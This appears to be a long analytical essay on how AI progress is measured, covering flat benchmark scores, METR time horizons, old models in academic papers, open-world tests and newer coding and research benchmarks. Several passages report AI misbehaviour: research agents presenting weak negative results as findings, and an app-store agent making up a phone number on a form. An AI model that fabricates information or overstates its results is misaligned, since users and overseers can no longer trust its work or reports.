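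The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their research directions were close to those of the human authors, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the papers in OpenAI's own scaffold, so poor elicitation is less likely to explain the result.

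The sample is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have come out since, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Both tests are consistent with the evidence that AI speeds up researchers. An agent that does all the engineering but judges results badly can still save a lot of time for someone who judges them well, and Anthropic's employees describe their work roughly this way. But the tests are evidence against the larger claim that models could already replace those researchers and that the benchmarks don't show it.

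### A test for claims of unmeasured gains

Suppose a company says model B makes programmers twice as fast as model A does, although the two have the same benchmark scores. To compare them fairly, evaluators would give similar programmers the same tasks and budget, and assign the models at random. They should choose the tasks beforehand, including long ones that people would refuse to do without AI. They should also count something users want, such as accepted bug fixes, instead of lines of code.

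The choice of cases can decide the result. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude chose a bad next step, and asked models what they would have done instead. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher chose well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both figures, the second in a footnote.

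Someone without a stake in the claim should then check the work, ideally without knowing which model helped produce it. METR did this kind of check when it asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Anthropic, by contrast, used another Claude model as the judge when it reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, and that judge may overlook the same mistakes as the model it judges.

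The company should also say in advance what result would prove it wrong. If the trial's 95% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.7 to 2.4, the result supports the claim. If it runs from 0.9 to 1.3, the claim is false for those people and tasks. An interval from 0.9 to 2.5 would be inconclusive, and the company couldn't cite it as support. METR's result for the returning programmers converts to a speed-up between 0.92 and 1.61 times. By this standard, it would refute a claim that AI had doubled their speed on the tasks they submitted. It can't refute the claim for the tasks they withheld, which is why METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay.

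Anthropic's twelvefold figure doesn't meet any of these conditions. Staff compared their work with an imagined alternative, no outsider has checked what they produced, and nobody has said what evidence would count against the figure. The eightfold code count is easier to test. Anthropic could sample its older human code and its newer AI code, remove unneeded lines, and have engineers who don't know which is which judge how much of the rest was worth writing. If less than half of the new code was as worthwhile as the old, the real increase would be under fourfold, and by Kwa's basic formula, research output would have risen less than twofold.

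## How flat scores are used in public debate

Developers who claim large unmeasured gains often hear the reply that benchmark scores have barely risen, so AI must have stalled. The reply depends on four premises:

1. The benchmark measures the ability that matters.
2. The score had room to rise.
3. Evaluators tested the newest models, with settings that brought out their ability.
4. Other measures were flat as well.

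If all four hold, AI probably did stall over the period the scores cover. It could still start improving again a month later, so anyone who predicts that AI will stay where it is must also explain why the sources of progress have run out.

### The reception of GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, its first major new model in more than two years. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any field. Users soon posted examples of the model's basic errors, and about 3,000 people signed a petition to bring back an older model. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, reports that Altman later said OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release.

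In *GPT-5*, Marcus judged GPT-5 "barely better" than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, and worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. He took this as further evidence that pure scaling, or training ever larger models on more data, won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. When Marcus says AI has hit a wall, he means "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others", especially on problems unlike those in the training data.

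In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport started from scores that had risen. OpenAI announced GPT-5 with more than two dozen charts and graphs, and Newport accepted that the model seemed to write better code, but he found the gains narrow, like those of a software update. In his account, bigger models had stopped bringing big improvements, so companies had turned to post-training, which refines an already trained model for particular kinds of task. He quoted Marcus's remark that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, even though the newer ones scored higher. This complaint that benchmarks overstate practical gains is nearly the reverse of an argument from flat scores.

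Marcus describes in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* how the story of disappointment spread through CNN, the technology site Futurism and The New Yorker. Wilkins wrote in Futurism's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* that progress was "slowing down to a crawl". The article's evidence is Marcus's remark about companies, a comment from one Edinburgh researcher, a survey on whether current methods would lead to AGI, and a 2023 comment by Bill Gates. None of these measures the rate of progress. Wilkins also calls benchmarks an unreliable measure, then cites slowing growth on them as a further sign of trouble.

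Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 was about unmet promises. Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered* quotes Newport as saying that the model wasn't the transformative technology the public had been promised. His criticism was fair, but a model can fall far short of its maker's promises and still be much better than the previous one.

### The four premises applied to GPT-5

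Scores on ARC-AGI-2 had room to rise. OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% on it in May 2025, according to the benchmark's paper by François Chollet and colleagues. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was close to its ceiling by early 2026.

The name GPT-5 covered several models, and software chose which one answered. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index at its high setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting. Someone who asked GPT-5 a question could get an answer from either setting. Complaints about GPT-5 were honest reports on a product, but they were poor evidence of what the best AI could do.

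Other measures rose. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it had tested by March 2025, at 59 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, at 4 hours 49 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most of that year's progress occurred. The small number of tasks is a good reason to doubt the exact rate of progress. But the data hardly support a stall, since even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.5, 1 hour 49 minutes, is above the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

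Marcus's comparison with Grok 4 measures OpenAI's lead over its rivals more than the progress of AI as a whole. If ability rises by 12 points a year and companies release a new leading model every month, each release beats the last by one point, so every launch looks disappointing even though progress has not slowed.

For programmers, at least, ARC-AGI-2 did not measure the ability that mattered, because their work changed within months for reasons unrelated to the test's visual puzzles.

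### What followed

Newport expected "steady but gradual advances", with dramatic change in a few fields such as programming. Programming did change dramatically, but many programmers experienced the change as sudden rather than gradual. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates it to November 2025 and quotes Simon Willison, who describes models getting slightly better and crossing "an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems become possible. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

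The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the half year that included this change. The change is a good example of a practical gain outrunning a score, but the evidence for it is testimony, and programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster.

Some of the testimony has since changed. *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes Newport's survey of more than 300 developers in the winter of 2025–26, most of whom had moved from writing code to instructing agents. Newport called the speed of the shift stunning. One senior engineer had told him that a week's task now took two days, but months later wrote that code from Claude Code had crashed his company's product twice and that he had gone back to writing most code by hand. Newport now argues that almost every breakthrough since summer 2025 has been in code or mathematics.

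*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is one exception. It scores a forecaster's list of things AI was unlikely to do that year, including playing Pokémon or a similarly hard game as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and in June Claude Fable finished another game in the series in about 50 hours.

Marcus's record is mixed. GPT-5's weak performance on ARC-AGI-2, which he had pointed out, was poor evidence of a lasting limit. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the test, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Marcus's broader claim, that progress would be uneven, has held up better. That same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge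 has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov led to little outside chess. Alpöge guided the AI for months, and the work relied on the proof checker Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, tools that have no equivalent in medicine or business.

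Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. METR's November update supports him. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review, companies have used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve models at code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but the method is harder to apply where success is less well defined.

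Marcus's financial predictions are a separate matter. In Newport's article, he put the market for generative AI at $50 billion, or perhaps $100 billion, but gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he expected people to remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. Nearly a year later, when AI shares were falling, he conceded in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that high valuations had lasted much longer than he had expected. Share prices are a poor guide to technical progress, since AI shares were falling in the same month as the Riemann proof.

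### Reliability, other work and generality

The critics' best points hold even if AI hasn't stalled. One is that a model isn't reliable if it succeeds only half the time. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking an AI's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes every failed attempt. At 50% success, delegating the task takes 50 minutes on average, which saves ten. If checking takes 30 minutes, it saves nothing. At 98% success with a 20-minute check, delegating takes about 21 minutes. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* raises the same problem, asking why, if AI can do hour-long tasks, people still spend so much time on emails that take less than an hour to write.

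METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a note by one of the method's main authors, agrees that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. It adds that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the share of work people can hand over, because a more capable AI's failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Bits In, Bits Out* describes reliability as almost flat for many tasks. METR's 80% time horizons have grown at about the same rate as its 50% horizons, which seems to contradict this, but part of the agreement comes from calculating both from the same two-parameter curve. Those figures therefore can't settle whether reliability is improving as fast as ability.

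The critics are also right that software tasks don't represent all work. METR's author estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for real-world coffee making is only about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid freelance jobs, the price of a job doesn't predict whether a model can do it. Since better-paid jobs should take people longer, human effort may not always be a good measure of how hard a task is for AI.

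High benchmark scores don't show that a model has general ability. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that developers train for them. They cite medical models that stayed accurate when researchers removed key information from the questions, which suggests the models were using some shortcut. This is a strong argument against inferring AGI from benchmark scores. But if a benchmark measures general ability poorly, critics can't use a flat score on it to show that general ability has stopped growing.

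### Against the METR graph

People usually answer claims that AI progress has stalled by citing METR's chart of rising time horizons, so critics have examined it closely. In *Against the METR graph*, published by the newsletter Transformer, Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart.

METR scored its tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as changing conditions and costly mistakes. On the messier half, no model in METR's original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that METR found fairly consistent results across levels of messiness, but that all the tasks were fairly tidy. They averaged 3.2 on a 16-point scale and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

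Witkin's more serious objection concerns the completion times recorded for humans. For the main set of tasks, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by engineers recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. When METR compared engineers like these with its own staff on problems from METR's own code, the staff were 5 to 18 times faster. If the recorded times are too long, METR has also overestimated the models' time horizons.

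METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, but its researcher addresses several of these points in the January note. The researcher accepts that top engineers would be faster and that a single model's horizon is imprecise, but defends the long-run trend, arguing that the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in the human times would change the doubling time very little.

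The arithmetic mostly supports METR. If every human task time is too long by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same, but models reach a given horizon later. With horizons doubling every seven months, the delay is about 16 months if the times are 5 times too long and about 29 months if they are 18 times too long.

Witkin replies that the error probably isn't uniform, because expertise may save more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose the time estimates are right for one-minute tasks, but an expert would need only one hour for the tasks rated at five hours. A measured rise from one minute to five hours (8.2 doublings) would then be a true rise from one minute to one hour (5.9 doublings). If METR had measured a doubling time of seven months, the true one would be almost ten. This is a substantial correction, but horizons would still be growing exponentially.

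Witkin is also right that METR's published error bars leave out uncertainty about the human times. The January note says that adding random errors to those times made little difference, but systematic errors don't tend to cancel out as random ones do. The note also reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague, that METR only estimated the length of most of the longest tasks, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes several other changes to the model as relatively unlikely to move results outside the stated error bars.

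Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the tasks in training. But leaving out the public tasks cut METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by less than half. METR's chart is good evidence that models have improved quickly at tidy software tasks, but weak evidence for any exact time horizon or for a recent acceleration.

### Old models in academic papers

Academic research can make AI look stuck even when scores are rising, because many papers test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September) searched a research database for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. A language model extracted details from each abstract and from the full text of 4,766 papers.

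In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model available at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about eight points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between tested and available models has been widening by about four points a year. If the best available models gained 15 points a year, the models in published papers would gain only 11, and someone who judged AI by those papers would miss about a quarter of its progress.

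The lag clearly exists, but its size is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication for the rest. With no delay, the median gap would be 14.84 points, and with a year's delay it would be 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, it was 3.52. Many authors also wrote only "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5. Using the date to interpret that name lowers the overall median to about nine points.

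Missing settings are a clearer problem. Among 524 full papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Among abstracts, which are all that many people read, 2.2% did. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every applicable setting.

Results from one model often become claims about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class, and the odds of an abstract doing so have risen by about 23% a year. They describe an invented but typical case in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with no reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper reports that AI fails at it, and a policy paper cites the claim.

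The researchers expected papers with negative conclusions to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no evidence of this. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20. So the lag affects positive papers too. A two-year-old finding that AI tutors students well, or refuses dangerous requests, may be as out of date as a negative one. The audit can't show that any particular conclusion is wrong, because a newer model might fail the same test.

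### How enthusiasts and developers use scores

The opposite habit is to celebrate scores that rise and find fault with those that don't. OpenAI filled GPT-5's announcement with charts. In February 2026, after scores on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, it audited the benchmark and stopped reporting it. It reran ARC-AGI-3 with its own settings when its score was low, and declared an era of AGI when its score reached 99.9%. Each criticism of a benchmark had merit. But OpenAI's detailed audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that its model had not consistently solved, where reviewers were likely to find tests that reject correct answers and unlikely to find tests that accept wrong ones. OpenAI also looked for memorized solutions and found them in its own model.

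Enthusiasts have read METR's trend as a forecast of AGI within five years. Second Thoughts explains that this doesn't follow, because the trend predicted only that within that time AI could do many software tasks that take a person a month, if the results generalize to real software work. Other abilities may improve more slowly.

Citing several measures helps only if they are independent. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* says three measures are growing faster than exponentially: METR's time horizons, a similar measure from the UK AI Security Institute, and GDPval, in which professional judges compare AI's work with that of human experts. The first two measure programming in human hours, so they could share faults. If the GDPval score is the share of comparisons that AI wins, it can't pass 100%, so it can't keep growing like that for long.

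People sometimes make claims about AI progress without any measure of it. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that new models went from doing "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". He didn't say whose tasks, how he had counted them or how often the AI succeeded. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann proof beside a "candidate" theory of quantum gravity, as if proofs and proposals were equally secure. The results appeared within the ten days it refers to, but by Marcus's account the Riemann proof took months.

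A count of successes is also hard to interpret without the number of failures. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company hadn't disclosed its procedure or failure rate, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the method would work outside mathematics. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch counted solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. That rate is still extraordinary for open research problems, and it describes the model much better than the count of 372 alone.

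An accurate rising chart may still not show what people want it to. In September 2026 Anthropic published one on how much of its work AI does, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, replied that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He said AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear.

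Critics can be selective too. In one post about GPT-5, Marcus cited its weak result on ARC-AGI-2 and also complained that companies game benchmarks. These two points can be consistent, because failing a test that is easy to game is more informative than passing it. But the failure shows only that the model lacks an ability under those settings. To show that progress has stopped, a critic also needs a fair comparison with earlier models.

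### When a flat score is evidence of stagnation

A flat score is strong evidence that AI has stalled only if the score would probably have risen otherwise. Suppose an official thinks a stall and continued progress are equally likely. On a nearly saturated test, the score might have a 95% chance of staying flat if AI had stalled and an 80% chance if it were improving. A flat score should then raise the official's estimate of a stall from 50% to only 54%. On a harder, well-run test, the chance of a flat score might still be 95% if AI had stalled but only 15% if it were improving. A flat score should then raise the estimate to 86%.

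In practice, a flat score deserves that much weight only if it passes these checks:

- The best score is well below the highest one a model could reach honestly, after allowing for faulty problems.
- The test is large enough to detect a gain that matters. With 200 independent problems and scores near 60%, the margin of error for the difference between two models is almost ten points, so "no significant improvement" could hide a rise of eight.
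- The period is long enough. If scores on that test used to rise by 12 points a year, it takes about ten months for the missing gain to exceed the margin of error.
- The models include the newest ones from several developers, at settings customers can buy, and a larger budget no longer raises their scores.
- At least one measure with different tasks is also flat, and so is some measure of real use.

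The reaction to GPT-5 failed most of these checks because it covered one company's launch and a few days of use. A rise in scores needs similar checks. The evaluator should give the old and new models the same budget and scaffold, look for memorized answers, and report the failures.

Journalists can avoid most overstatements by naming the model, the test and the settings. "AI progress has slowed to a crawl" could have been "GPT-5 scored below Grok 4 on a set of visual puzzles but above OpenAI's earlier models on programming tests". "AI fails at diagnosis" could have been "GPT-4o mini, without reasoning or web search, failed at diagnosis in tests last March". Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the most important details take about two sentences in a paper. If a paper leaves them out, journalists should mention that in the news story.

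Officials should distinguish a test that found no improvement from one that couldn't have detected any. If the top models all score about 90% on a test where that is the highest achievable score, a briefing should state that the test can no longer show whether new models are better. Saying that capabilities have levelled off would be a guess. The briefing should describe GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 as a perfect score on puzzle games with the developer's adapter, and make no claim about general intelligence.

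## Evaluations that keep registering progress

Evaluators usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the replacement may not last. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's designers tried to keep the answers out of training data by using private code from start-ups and public code under licences that discourage commercial reuse. Top models scored about 23% at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the best score reached 80.3% within eight months, and that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

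Evaluators can also change what they measure. They can give models a few long, real tasks, compare how models solved problems they all got right, grade the work by a stricter standard, or measure how much computing power a model needs to match an expert.

### A few long tasks in the real world

Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and 17 co-authors made the case for open-world evaluations in May 2026. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* classifies tests along five dimensions:

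- Openness: whether the AI deals with live users, services or platforms instead of a closed test environment.
- Complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on each other.
- Number of tasks: whether there are few enough for evaluators to study each one closely.
- Human intervention: whether people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
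- Method: whether the verdict rests mainly on reading the record of what the AI did or on a single overall score.

A test can count as open-world without meeting all five criteria. For example, Anthropic had Claude agents work in a closed environment to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues still count this test as open-world because it was a single long task and people judged the quality of the result.

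The same group started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such tests regularly. In the first, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the bureaucracy, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's questionnaires. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, filled in the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

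People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were necessary because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received. A benchmark that failed every run needing help would have recorded a zero.

The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went to development and submission. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. A person could have done that checking, so the total makes the ability look about 40 times as expensive as it is. At $25 per app, a spammer could submit 100 apps for about $2,500 in model fees. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published.

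Reporting only that the agent succeeded would also have overstated its work. The app's sound switch does nothing, and its store screenshots have visible formatting errors. When a form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. The researchers discovered this only by reading the logs, and they suspect they encouraged the fabrication by telling the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

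Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge many limits. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, partly because the internet changes and may later contain the answer. Judging the result takes expert time, and people who study a log of hundreds of millions of tokens will miss things. Each intervention makes it harder to say how much the AI did alone.

The small samples are the biggest obstacle to comparing models. If agent A succeeds at a task 60% of the time and agent B 90%, one run of each puts B ahead only 36% of the time. They tie 58% of the time, and A is ahead the other 6%.

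People can also disagree about what an impressive demonstration shows. The C compiler cost about $20,000 and could compile Linux, but the code it produced was less efficient than what the standard free compiler produces with optimization turned off. Once the compiler reached around 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. Enthusiasts compared it with what earlier AI could do, while critics compared it with what a good engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to state beforehand what a success would show. They also recommend rehearsals, live monitoring, and publishing the logs, the costs and every human intervention.

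### Comparing correct answers

Two models can get the same score for fixing a program even if one goes straight to the fault and the other tries six wrong fixes first. The difference is visible in their transcripts, the full records of their reasoning, messages and tool use.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences predict how well models do on harder problems. The researchers simulated saturation with past results. For each half-year, they took problems that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. Another language model then compared pairs of correct transcripts and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used earlier models of known ability to convert these judgments into ability estimates, then checked the estimates against results on the harder problems they had held back.

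For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. This 5.3-fold reduction overstates the method's advantage, because the baseline assumes every new model has the average ability of the older ones. A forecast that assumed continued improvement would probably have beaten the baseline too. The gain was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where transcripts record many actions.

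The advantage of reading transcripts also shrank under a stricter definition of saturation. In the main test, some of the models had failed some of the "saturated" problems. When the researchers kept only problems that every model had solved, the error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. In science it was 118%, so reading transcripts was worse than ignoring them, but in coding it was only 19%.

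The method failed worst when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Under the simple formula relating ability to difficulty, a judge that far off would give a model a 5% to 11% chance of solving a problem it actually solves half the time. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges reduced the squared error by only about half. An official who relied on these judges would have missed much of a sharp jump in ability.

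Companies often keep their models' reasoning private, which removes useful evidence. In coding, though, the judges still beat the baseline without seeing that reasoning on all six closed models tested.

The comparisons cost $55 to $105 per half-year in judge fees, plus the cost of producing the transcripts. At that price, evaluators could routinely compare transcripts from saturated coding and cybersecurity tests. A clear difference gives them a reason to run a more expensive test, but if the judge finds none, they have learned little, especially about a new kind of model.

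### Code that a maintainer would accept

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The benchmark tests whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the code, would accept a model's change. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. A solution that fails any of the criteria they marked as blockers scores zero. The other criteria, such as readability, add to the score.

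The grading combines ordinary tests with judgments by a language model. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault. A tool also adapts the graders' tests to each solution, so that a correct fix doesn't fail just for using a different function name, as some did in SWE-bench Verified.

In one task, the agent had to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was the same, but a later change to the function could have sent the two parts to different places. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

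Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also tests thoroughness, such as whether an agent that learns of a bug in one place fixes it elsewhere too. OpenAI had criticized SWE-bench Verified for requiring repairs that the problem description didn't mention. FrontierCode deliberately requires such repairs, but only if an agent could be expected to infer them from the instructions and the code. Good engineers may disagree about which repairs those are, so the benchmark depends on the maintainers' judgment.

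The new version separates models much better. Eight models that scored within 10.7 points of each other on version 1.1 span 27.8 points on version 2.0. Gemini 4 Argon trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 7.1 points on the old version (47.5% vs. 54.6%) and by 19.2 on the new one (26.3% vs. 45.5%). Scores still have room to rise, since Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Some evidence suggests that the scores match experience. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's staff recall that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest tasks, up from about 10% for the previous Opus model. They first suspected a bug, but using the model convinced them that the gain was real. This is a customer's story on the developer's website, so it is weak evidence without independent tests.

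Cognition also trains its own coding models, so it has an interest in the results. SWE-2, apparently one of them, fell from third of the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, so the new version doesn't seem to favour it. But the tasks are private, and outsiders can't check the grading. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but in one place they apply that figure to wrong solutions that pass and in another to all grading errors.

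Tasks written this carefully are expensive. The first version had 150, which at 40 hours each is 6,000 hours of expert work, or $600,000 at $100 an hour.

A company can test models more cheaply on its own code, but the test may still leave little room for scores to rise. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks that the data company took from changes its engineers had already accepted. The best agent solved 62 of them at least once in three tries. Snowflake can still use the test to find the cheapest agent that can do the work, but a much better model could solve only three more tasks.

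### Efficiency compared with experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets their results. Each of its eight AI research tasks comes with 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The tested model only proposes experiments and draws conclusions. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the tested model can't score higher by being better at programming. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

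The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results, measured on the same tasks, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

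These two trends are compatible if extra computing time brings diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a score, and the expert ends at 1.0. A model that is twice as efficient as the expert ends at 1.1, and one that is eight times as efficient ends at 1.3. Efficiency has quadrupled between the two models, but the final score has risen by only 18%. The second model would greatly benefit a company short of chips, while someone who only wants the best result would see a modest gain.

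The comparison with experts could understate AI performance because Jaffe and Sherburn set a model's average run against the best human attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a human attempt $9,123, so the money for one expert attempt would pay for 32 AI runs.

But the tasks also suit AI, because they give quick and clear scores. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, as often happens in real research, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never attempted the tasks without the scoring method. Models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but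 neither did any of the experts' submissions.

If each expert made one attempt, the human baseline cost about $219,000. Testing a new model six times on each task would then cost about $13,500 at Opus 5.5's prices. The baseline can be reused, but it also has a ceiling, because a model gets no credit for how far its final score exceeds the expert's. Jaffe and Sherburn already compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the results into human units.

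### A working programme

A public evaluator could combine these methods and drop individual tests when they no longer register progress. The costs in this example assume 100 reserve tasks that take 40 hours each to write, at $100 an hour. They exclude the cost of the evaluator's own staff.

| Part | What the evaluator does | When | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend series | Runs the same tests with the same scaffold and budgets | At each major release | Model fees |
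| Reserve set | Runs secret tasks that the best models mostly fail | Twice a year | $400,000 to write, plus model fees |
| Open-world tasks | Sets three new real tasks and reads the logs | Every quarter | $1,000 to $20,000 per task |
| Transcript comparison | Compares correct runs on saturated tests | Twice a year | $110 to $210 a year |

The trend series should include margins of error, as Epoch AI's capability index does. The index gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of 126.2, with an interval of 120.8 to 130.1, and GPT-4o (May 2024) a score of 128.8, with an interval of 124.2 to 130.7. Because these intervals overlap so much, the 2.6-point rise is weak evidence of improvement.

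The reserve set needs tasks hard enough to keep measuring progress as models improve. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34 tasks on which an agent can work for up to 20 hours, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped develop, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code.

One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Five runs of that task would cost $13,000 for one model, so an evaluator could afford only a few tasks of this size. The scoring method also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 56% of MirrorCode tasks, but models that fail a task typically still pass at least 90% of its tests. Scoring by the share of tests passed would make the benchmark look almost saturated, even though no model has completed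 any of the largest programs.

The evaluator should announce each open-world task before running it and publish the failures. Otherwise it could try ten tasks, report only the two successes, and make almost any model look impressive.

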